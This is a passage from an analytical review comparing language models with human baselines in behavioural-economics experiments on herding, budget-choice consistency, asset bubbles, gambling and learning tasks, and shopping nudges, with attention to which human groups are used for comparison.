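Cipriani and Guarino had already tested undergraduates from New York University and University College London in *Herd Behavior in a Laboratory Financial Market* (2005). The students traded in groups of 12, and each drew a coloured chip from a bag as a signal. When the price moved with each trade, they followed their signal 65 per cent of the time, abstained 22 per cent and traded against it 13 per cent.

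It would be easy to compare the students' 65 per cent with the models' 61 per cent and conclude that students are more rational than models. But the students decided after seeing one signal, whereas the models had to give the right answer for both. To put them on the same scale, suppose that each signal is equally likely. A trader who follows one signal and abstains on the other then follows the signal half the time, and so does a trader who buys on both. For the professionals, this gives

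45.7 + 19.6/2 + 19.0/2 = 65.0 per cent.

The next table applies the same conversion to the other decisions and to each model. It also includes results from a 2005 online experiment by Drehmann, Oechssler and Roider, reported in *Herding and Contrarian Behavior in Financial Markets*. These results come from the version of the experiment closest to the standard market, in which signals were right 66 per cent of the time.

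| Group | Followed signal | Abstained | Traded against signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undergraduates | 65 | 22 | 13 |
| Finance professionals | 65 | 22 | 13 |
| Online participants | 59 | 24 | 17 |
| Average of the four models | 80 | 15 | 5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 69 | 23 | 9 |
| Nova Pro | 69 | 31 | 0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 85 | 6 | 9 |
| Llama 3 70B | 99 | 0 | 1 |

Students and professionals followed their signals equally often, to the nearest percentage point. Hansen and Lee had a sensible reason for preferring professionals, since readers who care about financial markets would have doubted a result based on students. But using students would have led to the same conclusion for the standard market. All four models followed their signals more often than either group, although for two of them the difference was only about 4 percentage points. With 32 professionals in four groups, a difference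 that small could easily be due to chance.

Hansen and Lee's description of the earlier experiments as experiments on undergraduates does not fit the study by Drehmann and colleagues. Its 6,419 participants had an average age of 28, and more than 40 per cent had or were working on a doctorate. They included 267 McKinsey consultants, who took part in separate groups. Under one version of the instructions, 54 per cent of the consultants' decisions agreed with the theory, compared with 53 per cent of the other participants'. Under a later version, the figures were 58 and 56 per cent. Neither difference was statistically significant.

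Professionals and students do not always match this closely. *Information Cascades* (Alevy, Haigh and List, 2007) reports the herding experiment from Fréchette's review in which professionals did slightly worse than students, so students would, if anything, have been the stricter baseline.

### When following others pays

In theory, trading on one's own signal is the best policy in the standard market. In the other two markets it sometimes loses money, but Hansen and Lee still call it rational. They say it may be better for financial stability, even when copying others would earn the individual more. Stability is a reasonable concern for a central bank, but this use of "rational" describes what is good for the market rather than for the trader.

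In the market where news was rare, herding would have been profitable in about 37 per cent of the models' decisions, but the models never herded. The professionals made the same trade on both signals 12 per cent of the time. Cipriani and Guarino report that the professionals herded more in this market than in the standard one, though less than they should have according to the theory, and that contrarian behaviour disappeared. Some of the decisions counted against the professionals were therefore probably profitable. This can't explain the whole gap, because even if all 12 per cent were correct, the professionals would reach only 63 per cent.

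Hansen and Lee also ran the market with a price fixed at 50, for which there are student results but no professional ones. The models traded on their own signals in more than 99 per cent of decisions. Cipriani and Guarino's students did so less consistently. In 58 cases, the earlier trades clearly contradicted the student's signal. The students followed the earlier traders in 52 per cent of these cases, abstained in 26 per cent and followed their own signal in 22 per cent. Even allowing for earlier traders' mistakes, following the others was the right choice in 93 per cent of these cases. The models had a stronger reason to follow the others, since nearly every trade they saw reflected a real signal, but they never did.

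Measuring agreement with the theory therefore removes most of the models' lead. In the fixed-price market, 83 per cent of the students' decisions agreed with the theory. Herding would have been profitable in about 38 per cent of the models' decisions. In those cases, a model that trades on its own signal is right only if the signal agrees with the crowd. If both signals count equally, the models were wrong in half of those cases, which makes about 19 per cent of all their decisions wrong and 81 per cent right. The students' figure, however, covers only the signals they actually drew, which would agree with the crowd more often than not. Weighting the models' signals in the same way would give them a score of about 86 to 88 per cent, a few points above the students.

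### Why the models followed their signals

Hansen and Lee asked the models to explain each decision and had Claude 3.7 Sonnet classify the explanations. In about 63 per cent of them, the model calculated the asset's value from its own signal, without using the other traders' decisions. This method gives a value of 70 for a white signal and 30 for a blue one.

A trader who reasons like this looks rational as long as the price stays between 30 and 70. In the rare-news market the price stayed near 50, and 97 per cent of the models' decisions were rational. In the standard market a single purchase takes the price to 70, where a white signal no longer seems to offer a profit, so the trader abstains. Above 70 the trader sells on either signal, which explains the contrarian cascades. One model bought at 15.52 with a blue signal because it valued the asset at 30. The low price already reflected earlier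 sales, and the correct value was about 7.

The models therefore scored well in large part because they ignored other traders, which happened to be harmless at moderate prices. The exception is Llama 3, which used this shortcut in only 4 to 14 per cent of its explanations and referred to the market's history more often than the other models.

People's contrarian trades may be better justified. If earlier traders made mistakes, a very high price is probably too high, and selling despite a white signal can be sensible. According to Cipriani and Guarino, this reasoning justified the students' contrarian trades when prices were extreme, but not when they were more moderate.

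Drehmann and colleagues found a similar pattern across fields of study. Physicists followed the theory most closely and earned the least, while psychologists followed it least and earned the most. Psychologists were more willing to trade against a high or low price, which was sometimes profitable because other people had made errors. These differences in earnings were small compared with the variation between individuals, and across all participants, decisions that followed the theory earned more on average. Still, a baseline of physicists would be harder for a model to beat on "rationality" but easier on profit.

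Doubts about other traders cannot explain most of the human departures from theory. In one version of the online experiment, participants could see every earlier signal as well as every earlier trade, so they did not have to trust anyone's judgement. They still made the correct choice only 65 per cent of the time.

### Advice about profit and reversed colours

A bank that used a language model for trading would probably try to make it maximise profit. Hansen and Lee imitated this by telling the models when herding was optimal. For example, when buying was the best choice on either signal, they wrote in the prompt that "it is optimal to follow the herd and buy regardless of the signal".

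With this advice, which was meant to increase their profits, the models herded in 47 per cent of decisions in the rare-news market, and their average expected profit rose from 3.8 to 15.0 lire, the experiment's currency. But the share of "rational" decisions, Hansen and Lee's main measure, fell from 97 to 19 per cent, far below the professionals' 51 per cent.

The size of the gain is doubtful because the advice seems to have been wrong in some rounds. Three of the four models reportedly had an opportunity for optimal herding in 87.5 per cent of decisions, or seven rounds out of eight. But herding cannot be optimal in the first two rounds. In the first, there is nobody to follow. In the second, after one purchase, a blue signal brings the asset's value back to about 50 while the price has risen to 54, so the trader should sell rather than follow the first buyer. The maximum is therefore six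 rounds out of eight, or 75 per cent. In the fixed-price market, where the reported opportunities stay below this limit, the advice raised expected profit from 5.1 to 7.8 lire.

The professionals received no such advice, so their results are not a fair baseline for these runs. The advice also gave the models the answer, so the runs test whether models follow instructions more than whether they can work out when to herd. Nova Pro never herded in the rare-news market even with the advice. It usually followed one signal and abstained on the other.

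Another variation changed only the colours. The models behaved much as before when green meant good news and red meant bad news, but when Hansen and Lee reversed the two, the share of rational decisions in the standard market fell to 20 per cent, less than half the professionals' figure. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got every decision backwards, although the instructions explained what the colours meant. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was hardly affected, and Nova Pro remained mostly rational.

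Hansen and Lee suspect that reversed colours would confuse people too, but the professionals saw only white and blue. Finance professionals might be more easily confused than students because they work with screens where red often means a loss. Without a human group that has traded with the reversed colours, the 20 per cent shows that some models are fragile, but not that they are more fragile than people.

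### Models that herd more than people

Hashemi, Ji and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (October 2026), finding that populations of language models were generally far more prone to herding than people. They took their human baseline from Music Lab, an online experiment that Salganik, Dodds and Watts published in 2006. Participants could listen to 48 unfamiliar songs and download the ones they wanted. Those in eight separate "worlds" saw how often earlier participants had downloaded each song, while those in another world did not. A second experiment also sorted the songs by popularity.

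Hashemi and colleagues repeated this experiment with 13 models, from Google's small Gemma 3 4B to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Each world with visible recommendation counts had 720 agents, all copies of the same model with different ages, nationalities and musical tastes in their prompts. Each agent saw 48 song titles, picked four, read their lyrics and decided which to recommend. In these worlds, later agents also saw how many earlier agents had recommended each song.

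The main measure, Kullback–Leibler divergence, is how far the songs' shares of recommendations moved away from their shares in the world without counts. For each song, it multiplies the new share by the logarithm of the new share divided by the old one, and then adds up the results. If two songs each have half the recommendations without counts, but 80 and 20 per cent with them, the divergence is

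0.8 × ln(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.5) = 0.19.

The models' average divergence was about nine times the human figure when agents saw only the counts, and about four times when the songs were also ranked by popularity. In 15 of the 16 human worlds, later downloads were closer than earlier ones to what people chose without counts. The models showed no consistent shift back towards the choices they made without counts.

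Two other measures in the same paper give more mixed results. One is the correlation between a song's popularity with and without counts, which is lower when the crowd has more influence. The other is the rise in the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is zero when all songs are equally popular. The table separates the five reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, from the other eight.

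| Measure | People | Reasoning models | Other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation, counts only | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.49 |
| Correlation, sorted by popularity | 0.56 | 0.69 | 0.34 |
| Rise in inequality, counts only | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.34 |
| Rise in inequality, sorted by popularity | 0.31 | 0.19 | 0.44 |

On these measures, the reasoning models were influenced about as much as people or less, while the other models were influenced more. Divergence also varied widely between models. With sorted songs, GPT-5's was close to the human figure, and Gemma 3 4B's was more than eight times as high. Models that scored higher on a general test of ability tended to herd less, so the average for all 13 partly reflects how many weak models Hashemi and colleagues included.

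The two studies had no models in common, which may explain some of the disagreement with Hansen and Lee. The difference in tasks probably explains more. A rising price discourages traders from following others, whereas songs do not become more expensive as they become popular. Price cannot be the only reason, however, because the models in the trading experiment did not herd even when the price was fixed.

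A more likely reason is that the trading prompt gives the model a signal and its reliability. The model can use these to calculate a value without considering anyone else, and most of the explanations show it doing so. It can't calculate anything from a list of song titles, so a recommendation count may be the most useful information it has. Following the count is not clearly a mistake, because there is no correct song to recommend.

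The experiments also differed in size. A slight preference for popular songs can grow over 720 agents, because each one adds to the counts that the next one sees, but it has much less chance to grow over eight trades. When only the counts were visible, the first 30 agents' choices correlated with later choices in the same world at 0.76 to 0.98, depending on the model, compared with 0.32 for people. Hansen and Lee measured whether individual traders ignored their signals, while Hashemi and colleagues measured what happened to a whole population, so a model could easily do well on one test and badly on the other.

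Hansen and Lee used financial professionals as their human baseline because they wanted to draw conclusions about financial markets. Hashemi and colleagues are interested in recommender systems and automated evaluation, but their baseline is people choosing music for themselves. By Hansen and Lee's reasoning, people who choose songs for others, such as playlist editors, would be a better match.

Those people also did a different task. They listened to songs and downloaded them for themselves, while the models read lyrics and recommended songs to others. People chose how many songs to try, averaging just under four, while each model had to pick exactly four. People also tended much more strongly than the models to choose songs near the top of a list, so when the songs were sorted, people could look more influenced by popularity than they were. Hashemi and colleagues therefore treat the human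 results as a rough benchmark and call for a new experiment in which people do the same task as the models.

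## Consistent choices under a budget: students, the general public and GPT

Unlike the song experiment, *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2023) gave people and the model the same tasks. The researchers asked GPT-3.5 Turbo, a long-outdated OpenAI model, and a sample of American adults to divide a budget between two goods at many different prices. The model's choices contradicted each other less than the Americans' did. Its consistency score was also higher than those of Berkeley students and Dutch adults in similar experiments, but it fell below the Americans' score when the researchers presented the choices differently. For a weaker model, the result of the comparison depends on which human group is used.

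### How two choices can contradict each other

Economists call this method revealed preference because it uses purchases to infer what people prefer. If someone buys one basket of goods when they could have bought another for less, they must like the first basket more. Otherwise they could have bought the cheaper one and spent the savings on more goods.

Suppose a shopper spends $100 on meat and tomatoes on each of two days.

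| Day | Price per kilo: meat | Price per kilo: tomatoes | Basket bought | Cost of the other day's basket |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1 | $2 | 20 kg meat, 40 kg tomatoes | $65 |
| 2 | $2 | $1 | 45 kg meat, 10 kg tomatoes | $80 |

On day 1 the shopper could have bought the day 2 basket for $65, so they seem to prefer the day 1 basket. On day 2 they could have bought the day 1 basket for $80, but they spent $100 on the other one. No fixed ranking of the two baskets fits both choices.

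The efficiency index measures how serious a contradiction is. It is the share of the budget at which the contradiction disappears. If the shopper had slightly less than $80 on day 2, the day 1 basket would be out of reach, and buying something else would contradict nothing. The day 1 comparison would survive until the budget fell below $65, but breaking one of the two comparisons is enough, so the index is the larger of the two ratios:

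max(65/100, 80/100) = 0.80.

In effect, the shopper wasted 20 per cent of the budget on day 2, when $80 would have bought a basket they liked better.

A score of 1 means that a person's choices contain no contradictions. The index shrinks every budget by the same proportion until all the contradictions are gone, so one bad mistake can determine the whole score even when there are many choices. More choices also create more opportunities for contradiction. In *Consistency and Heterogeneity of Individual Behavior under Uncertainty*, Choi, Fisman and colleagues (2007) simulated 25,000 people who choose at random. About 20 per cent were perfectly consistent over 10 choices, about 4 per cent over 25 choices, and none over 50 choices.

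### GPT-3.5 and 115 Americans

In each of Chen and colleagues' tasks, the chooser divided 100 points between two goods. There were four pairs of goods: two risky assets, only one of which would pay out, with a 50% chance for each; money today and money in a month; money for oneself and money for a stranger; and meat and tomatoes. Each pair had a set of 25 tasks with randomly generated prices. GPT-3.5 completed each set 100 times, making 10,000 decisions in all.

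For the human baseline, Chen and colleagues recruited 347 people in July 2023 as a representative US sample through Prolific, an online platform where people take part in studies for pay. Everyone received $6, and one person in 30 also received a bonus, which usually depended on one of their decisions. The researchers randomly assigned people to three versions of the tasks. Judging by the sample sizes in their analysis, 115 people did the standard version. The researchers warned participants in the instructions that they might not be able to continue if they failed the comprehension questions.

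The table gives the average scores and the share of GPT runs and of people with no contradictions. The human shares follow from another statistic in the paper.

| Type of choice | GPT-3.5, average | People, average | GPT-3.5, no contradictions | People, no contradictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | 0.998 | 0.980 | 95% | 61% |
| Time | 0.997 | 0.985 | 89% | 79% |
| Social | 0.997 | 0.967 | 81% | 52% |
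| Food | 0.999 | 0.963 | 92% | 43% |

GPT-3.5's average score was significantly higher than people's in all four sets, but many people had perfect scores. If we draw one GPT run and one person at random from the risk set, there is about a 58 per cent chance that both have a perfect score. For the time set, the chance is 70 per cent. On risk, 61 per cent of people made no contradictory choices, so GPT-3.5 can outperform at most the other 39 per cent. Its higher average therefore depends on the minority who contradicted themselves, and does not show that the model is more consistent than a typical person.

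### Two other ways to present the same budgets

The standard version stated what one point would buy, such as $0.80. In a second version, Chen and colleagues stated how many points would buy one dollar, in this case 1.25. In a third, they replaced the free division of points with a list of 11 options. They gave the second and third versions to GPT-3.5 and to separate groups from the same American sample. The next table shows scores averaged over the four types of choice. The human scores for the second and third versions are estimates from the paper's regression results.

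| Version | GPT-3.5 | People |
|---|---|---|
| Amount per point | 0.998 | 0.974 |
| Points per unit | 0.844 | about 0.947 |
| List of 11 options | 0.851 | about 0.965 |

People became slightly less consistent, while GPT-3.5 went from just above them to about 10 points below on a 100-point scale. Chen and colleagues emphasise that the model's scores fell further than people's, but the ranking also reversed. This is stronger evidence than the earlier tests with television shows and reversed colours provided, because no people had tried the new version in those tests.

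The largest drop was in social choices with prices in points per unit, where GPT-3.5 scored 0.698. Random choices would score about 0.72 on average.

### Students in Berkeley and adults in the Netherlands

Choi, Fisman and colleagues had earlier studied the risk task with 93 people from undergraduate classes and staff at the University of California, Berkeley. Each participant made 50 choices in a laboratory, using a mouse to pick a point on a budget line. The average score was 0.954.

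In *Who Is (More) Rational?*, Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2014) gave nearly the same task to the general public. They drew 1,182 adults at random from an online panel designed to represent the Dutch-speaking population of the Netherlands, and each person made 25 choices. The average score was 0.881, according to the 2013 working paper of the same title. The next table compares GPT-3.5's three risk scores with those of the human groups.

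| Group or model | Choices in each set | Average score for risk |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, amount per point | 25 | 0.998 |
| American adults, amount per point | 25 | 0.980 |
| Berkeley students and staff | 50 | 0.954 |
| GPT-3.5, points per unit | 25 | 0.901 |
| Dutch adults | 25 | 0.881 |
| GPT-3.5, list of 11 options | 25 | 0.843 |
| Random choices | 25 | about 0.72 |

In the standard version, GPT-3.5 ranks above all three groups. The Berkeley participants faced a stricter test, so they might have matched or beaten the Americans over 25 choices, but they had little room to beat GPT-3.5's score of 0.998. When prices are given in points per unit, GPT-3.5 would look more rational than the Dutch baseline and less rational than the other two. Only the Americans are a fair comparison for this version, because some of them saw prices in the same form.

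The American and Dutch samples of the general public are further apart than either is from the Berkeley group. They differ by 9.9 points on the same 100-point scale, although researchers described both samples as nationally representative. Differences within the Dutch panel were smaller: 2.6 points between people with high and low education, 3.3 between high and low incomes, and 5.1 between young and old. The procedure may therefore matter more than who took part. The Americans typed in numbers, which makes it easy to repeat a rule such as "50 points each" exactly, while the Dutch had to find a point on a line. The comprehension questions may also have removed some confused Americans.

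It is hard to guess how American students would have scored. Young people were more consistent than old people in the Dutch panel, but Americans under 25 scored about 1.4 points lower than those aged 25 to 54, a difference that was only weakly significant. Asking GPT-3.5 to play a student would not help, because its scores hardly changed when Chen and colleagues told it to act as a young child, an elderly person, or someone with an elementary school or college education.

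### Simple rules that score perfectly

A high score seems to be informative about people. In the Dutch study, households whose main financial decision-maker scored one standard deviation higher had 15 to 19 per cent more wealth, after allowing for income, education and other characteristics. But choices get a perfect score if they fit any stable preference, even a foolish one.

Someone who always puts all 100 points into account A scores 1, because their choices never contradict each other. If a point pays $0.40 in A and $0.80 in B, and each account is equally likely to pay out, this person takes an even chance of $40 or nothing over an even chance of $80 or nothing. In the Dutch panel, 29 people almost always put everything into the same account.

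To detect such mistakes, the Dutch study combined each person's choices with a mirror image in which the two accounts and their prices were swapped. The accounts are equally likely to pay, so a sensible person should treat them alike, and the combined choices should still be consistent. Someone who always picks A appears to always pick B in the mirror image, so their combined choices are severely inconsistent. The Dutch average fell from 0.881 to 0.733 on this stricter test.

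GPT-3.5 may also have followed a simple rule, though a better one. Chen and colleagues fitted its choices to a standard formula with two parameters. One is the weight on the first good, and the other describes how strongly the chooser shifts towards whichever good is cheaper. For GPT-3.5, both were close to 0.5 in all four types of choice. If both are exactly 0.5, and a point buys M of the first good or N of the second, the share of points that goes to the first good is

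M / (M + N).

At rates of 0.8 and 0.2, this rule puts 80 points on the first good and 20 on the second. GPT-3.5's sample answers in the paper at these rates are close to this. It gave itself 80 points and a stranger 20, put 75 points on money today, and spent 70 on meat. The rule would also pass the mirror-image test, since it treats the two goods alike. But a chooser who splits points between meat and tomatoes the same way they split them with a stranger may be responding more to the numbers than to the goods.

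The proportional rule can also lose money. Suppose a point pays $0.80 today or $0.40 in a month. Someone who puts all 100 points on today receives $80, while someone who follows the rule receives $53.33 today and $13.33 in a month. Taking the $80 is better, since the person could save $13.33 of it for a month and still have more to spend now. The parameters for the American sample as a whole imply that people put nearly all their points on the date with the better rate. On this measure they did better than GPT-3.5, even though their average consistency was lower.

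If the model depends on such a rule, that could help explain why the other versions were so difficult for it. When the prompt gives prices in points per unit, the model has to convert them before it can apply the rule. Chen and colleagues suspect that it fell back on phrases common in its training data, such as "50-50 split" or "all or nothing". Following either phrase every time would produce consistent choices, but switching between them can produce contradictions.

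### Newer models and the same 115 people

Wang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models*, repeated the risk and social tasks with four newer models, again with 25 choices in each set and 100 runs. They recruited no new people and took their human baseline from Chen and colleagues' standard version. They also tried putting all 25 tasks into a single prompt instead of asking them one at a time.

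| Model or group | Risk | Social | Risk, single prompt | Social, single prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.000 | 0.994 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.980 | 0.994 | 0.739 | 0.889 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.953 | 0.968 | 0.841 | 0.756 |
| American adults | 0.980 | 0.967 | – | – |

Wang and colleagues found Llama significantly less rational than people in the risk task, but that finding depends on the choice of baseline. Llama's score of 0.953 is almost identical to the Berkeley average of 0.954 and well above the Dutch average of 0.881, so the same score could support a claim that Llama is less rational than people, about as rational, or more rational. Wang and colleagues note that average human scores in comparable risk experiments range from 0.881 to 0.980. The American sample they used for their statistical tests is at the top of that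 range, which makes it the strictest baseline available.

GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 both scored 1.000 for risk, so this test cannot distinguish them from each other or from the majority of Americans who made no contradictory choices. The two smaller models were much more sensitive to the procedure. Qwen's risk score fell from level with the Americans to little better than random choice when all the tasks were in one prompt.

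Lists of options had greatly lowered GPT-3.5's scores but did not significantly lower those of GPT-4o or DeepSeek-V3. Wang and colleagues did not retest prices in points per unit, so their results do not show whether newer models have also overcome that weakness.

They also ran a kind of Turing test to check whether a score drawn from a model looked at least as likely to be human as one drawn from a person. All four models passed. But as Liang warned about a similar test, a model can do well by always matching the most common human result, which in the risk task is a perfect score.

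Studies disagree about whether giving a model a role changes how consistently it chooses. Wang and colleagues found no significant effect for any of the ages, education levels or occupations they tried. But *Revealed Rationality* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Wen in which roles such as "economist" or "biotechnology expert" made the model's choices substantially less consistent. Researchers who ask a model to play the group in their human baseline should therefore also test it without the role.

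Other tests can detect more differences. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) uses a different measure of consistency in risky choices, and compares choices where the prompt states the odds with choices where the chooser has to infer them from a sample of outcomes. Reasoning models were generally more consistent than conversational ones. People became less consistent when they had to infer the odds, but none of the models did.

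*Revealed Rationality* also points out that the original GPT test used only two goods and fairly few budgets, and suggests that richer tests could be more demanding. Such tests are much easier to run on models than on people, who would have to make many more choices to provide a baseline.

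## Convenience samples described as "humans": price bubbles, learning tasks and shopping

Chen and colleagues recruited a representative sample of Americans, so readers know roughly whom the human average describes. Many other studies test people who were easier to reach and then draw conclusions about "humans". Four of them reach conclusions that seem hard to reconcile. They report that language models trade more rationally than people, make near-optimal decisions, respond far more strongly than people to cues in an online shop, and behave much like a randomly chosen human. The human participants in these studies were mostly students or members of an online panel.

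### Trading an asset worth 14

In *LLM Trading*, Henning, Ojha and colleagues (2025) used a market for a share whose true value every trader can work out. Each trader starts with 4 shares and 100 units of cash. In each of 30 periods, a share pays a dividend of 0.40 or 1.00 with equal probability (0.70 on average), and cash earns 5 per cent interest. At the end, the experimenters buy back every share for 14.

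These numbers keep the value at 14 throughout. In the last period, a share brings in an average dividend of 0.70 and then the final 14. Cash grows by 5 per cent over the same period, so the share is worth

(0.70 + 14) / 1.05 = 14.

The same calculation gives 14 for every earlier period. Someone who pays 31 for a share gives up 1.55 in interest each period for an average dividend of 0.70, and gets back only 14 at the end unless they sell it first. A bubble is a run of prices far above the true value.

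Six models, all now outdated, were tested in three markets each, and every market consisted of 20 identical copies of one model. People traded in 19 markets. The main measure is the average squared difference between the market price and 14. The table also gives the square root of this average, which is in the same units as the price.

| Traders | Average squared difference | Square root |
|---|---|---|
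| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.54 | 0.7 |
| GPT-4o | 0.79 | 0.9 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 3.10 | 1.8 |
| Mistral Large | 5.69 | 2.4 |
| Grok-2 | 17.33 | 4.2 |
| GPT-3.5 | 26.37 | 5.1 |
| People (average price in 19 markets) | 429.80 | 20.7 |

Squaring exaggerates the gap between people and Claude. The human figure is about 800 times Claude's, but the typical distance from 14 is about 28 times as large. The figure for GPT-3.5 is also doubtful. Elsewhere in the paper, GPT-3.5's average price is 16.48 with a standard deviation of 0.92, which implies an average squared difference of about 7. Neither point changes the ranking of models and people. The average price in the human markets was 31.31, and a quarter of the prices were 40 or more.

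Henning and colleagues conclude that the models' markets behave much more rationally "than humans". The humans were 342 people in 19 markets, about 18 in each. Three to five people in each market were students and staff recruited at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech), who took part in a laboratory there. The others, roughly three-quarters or more of the total, joined through Prolific, the online platform that Chen and colleagues used. Everyone in a market traded at the same price, so it is impossible to tell from the prices whether the Caltech participants would have done better on their own. For the same reason, the study has only 19 independent price histories.

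The people also worked under more pressure than the models. They had 20 seconds to enter their orders and 30 seconds to forecast prices, and they chose between lotteries after every round. The models had no lotteries and could write plans and lessons to read in later rounds. People had to pass a quiz before trading, but as the paper describes it, one correct answer out of five was enough. Mistakes also cost them little, because 200 units were worth $1. Someone who bought a share at 31 and held it to the end lost about 9 cents on the price.

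A price far from 14 does not prove that each trader was irrational, because paying 31 makes sense if somebody will pay 40 in the next round. The price measure was also a poor guide to individual success in markets that mixed all six models. Gemini 1.5 Pro, whose own markets Henning and colleagues classed as erratic, earned the second-highest average in the mixed markets, while GPT-4o, which they classed as rational, came fifth. The averages ranged only from 669 to 690 units, and a trader who never bought or sold could expect to finish with about 674.

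The results do support the narrower claim that copies of Claude 3.5 Sonnet or GPT-4o, trading among themselves, kept the price much closer to 14 than groups of mostly online participants trading under time pressure did.

### Whether professional traders would narrow the gap

In *Bubbles and Financial Professionals* (2020), Weitzel, Huber and colleagues tested 412 professionals and 502 students in 116 markets. They based their design on the same two earlier experiments as Henning and colleagues did. The professionals worked in areas such as trading and fund management. Most of the students were men studying management or economics, because the researchers wanted them to resemble the professionals.

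Two versions of the market encouraged bubbles, either by giving traders plenty of cash at the start or by adding more over time. Two others discouraged them, either by keeping cash scarce or by letting traders sell shares they did not own, which let them bet against a high price.

In the versions that encouraged bubbles, professionals overpriced the shares significantly less than students did and produced fewer and smaller bubbles. Bubbles still appeared in a quarter of the professionals' markets. In the versions that discouraged bubbles, none of the professionals' markets had one, and the two groups' prices were about equally accurate.

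The market in Henning and colleagues' study looks more like the versions that encouraged bubbles. Traders could not sell shares they did not own, and cash built up quickly. At the start, the cash in the market was about 1.8 times the value of the shares (100 / (4 × 14)). With interest and average dividends, the cash grew to about 11 times the shares' value by the end.

Professionals would therefore probably have kept prices closer to 14 than the Caltech and Prolific participants did. They would have had to cut the typical distance from 14 by three-quarters to match the figure reported for GPT-3.5, and by more than 96 per cent to match Claude. Professionals still produce bubbles in one market out of four, so they seem unlikely to have closed the whole gap.

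Changing the market might narrow the gap more than recruiting different people would. Even Weitzel and colleagues' students priced the shares well when cash was scarce or when they could bet against high prices. In such a market, researchers might find little difference between the better models and either human group.

Professionals also kept prices down in markets of four professionals and four students, which were about as efficient as markets with professionals alone. Weitzel and colleagues found that the professionals' scores on tests of cognitive skill did not explain their advantage, and suspect that experience in real markets does. If so, recruiting more students from a selective university would be a poor way to approximate a professional baseline. In Fréchette's review, by contrast, professionals usually did no better than students.

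### Three learning tasks in Xi'an

*Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used a much more uniform group. The study tested five models and 360 people, with 120 people on each of three psychological tasks. The people had an average age of 18.95 and came from several departments at two universities in Xi'an, China. The paper calls them only "participants", but most were almost certainly students. They earned an average of 30 yuan for about half an hour.

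In the Iowa Gambling Task, players choose a card from one of four decks in each of 80 rounds. Two decks pay large rewards but carry penalties that make them worse in the long run than the other two, which pay less each time. Players have to discover this from the results.

In the Cambridge Gambling Task, a coin is hidden in one of ten boxes, some red and some blue. Players see how many boxes are each colour, guess the colour of the box with the coin, and bet between 5 and 95 per cent of their points. In the Wisconsin Card Sorting Task, players match cards by colour, shape or number without knowing which rule applies. After eight correct matches in a row, the rule changes without warning.

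The table shows the difference between each model's average score and the human average, divided by the standard deviation. A positive number means the model did better. The last column shows the share of choices from the two good decks in the final ten rounds of the Iowa task, where choosing at random would give 50 per cent.

| Player | Iowa | Cambridge | Wisconsin | Good decks at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
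| GPT-4o | 1.14 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 71% |
| o4-mini | 2.44 | 1.16 | 1.22 | 96% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2.46 | 0.69 | 0.93 | 97% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1.97 | −0.48 | 0.93 | 97% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2.50 | 1.04 | −0.33 | 97% |
| People | – | – | – | 62% |

Neither GPT-4o's score on the Cambridge task nor DeepSeek-R1's on the Wisconsin task differed significantly from the human score. Choosing different people could also change some of the rankings in the table. A group that averaged half a standard deviation above these students on the Wisconsin task would overtake GPT-4o but still trail the other three models that outscored the students. On the Iowa task, a group better by the same margin would still trail all five models.

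A difference in memory aids may explain part of the lead. Li and colleagues gave people and models the same instructions, but before each choice the models also received a written record of every earlier choice and its result. In the card-sorting task, this record included the model's own reasoning from earlier rounds. People saw their score for the round and their running total but apparently had to remember how each deck had behaved, so students who could take notes would have been a closer match for the models.

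### What "near-optimal" means in the betting task

For the Cambridge task, Li and colleagues define the best strategy as always betting 95 per cent on the more common colour. This gives the highest expected score, but a single loss wipes out 95 per cent of the player's points. Players start each phase of eight rounds with 100 points. Suppose that each of the eight possible ratios, from 1:9 to 9:1, comes up once in a phase. The chance of winning all eight bets is then

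(0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.6)² = 0.091.

A player who does so finishes with almost 21,000 points, and these rare successes raise the expected score to about 2,060. But in 64 per cent of phases, the player loses at least twice and finishes with 14 points or fewer.

A more cautious player might bet 25 per cent when the boxes are split 6 to 4, 50 per cent at 7 to 3 or 8 to 2, and 75 per cent at 9 to 1. This strategy's expected score for a phase is only about 690, but its median is about 485. The player finishes with fewer than 100 points in only 17 per cent of phases.

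The students' bets followed a similar pattern, rising from about a quarter of their points when the colours were nearly balanced to much more when one colour dominated. DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini bet about 90 per cent whatever the odds. These two models come closest to the optimum if only expected points count, but betting like the students gives a better chance of finishing ahead. Li and colleagues acknowledge that healthy people do not usually play the supposedly optimal strategy, and that psychologists associate a failure to adjust bets with conditions such as addiction and depression.

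The total score therefore depends on both judgement and willingness to take risks. Gemini 1.5 Pro, unlike the students, picked the more common colour almost every time, but it scored below them because it usually bet less than 30 per cent. On the choice of colour alone, all five models did better than the students.

Li and colleagues write that age, gender and cultural background affect people's decisions. Their human participants were close in age and all in one city, so the study cannot show how the models compare with older adults or people elsewhere. The evidence supports the claim that most of these models, with a full written record, outscored young people at two Chinese universities on tasks with fixed rules and clear feedback.

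### Thirty online shoppers

The models look less impressive in *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (Cherep, Ma and colleagues, 2025). It tested 17 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on a simulated shopping website. Each model saw two similar products in separate browser tabs and had to add the "best" one to the cart. The products' ratings were within 10 percentage points of each other, and the more expensive one cost at most 50 per cent more than the other.

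In some trials, the researchers added a nudge, a short message meant to influence the choice. One message called a product a best seller, and another said it was the top pick of the review site Wirecutter. For comparison, 30 people from Prolific each made 50 choices between the same products.

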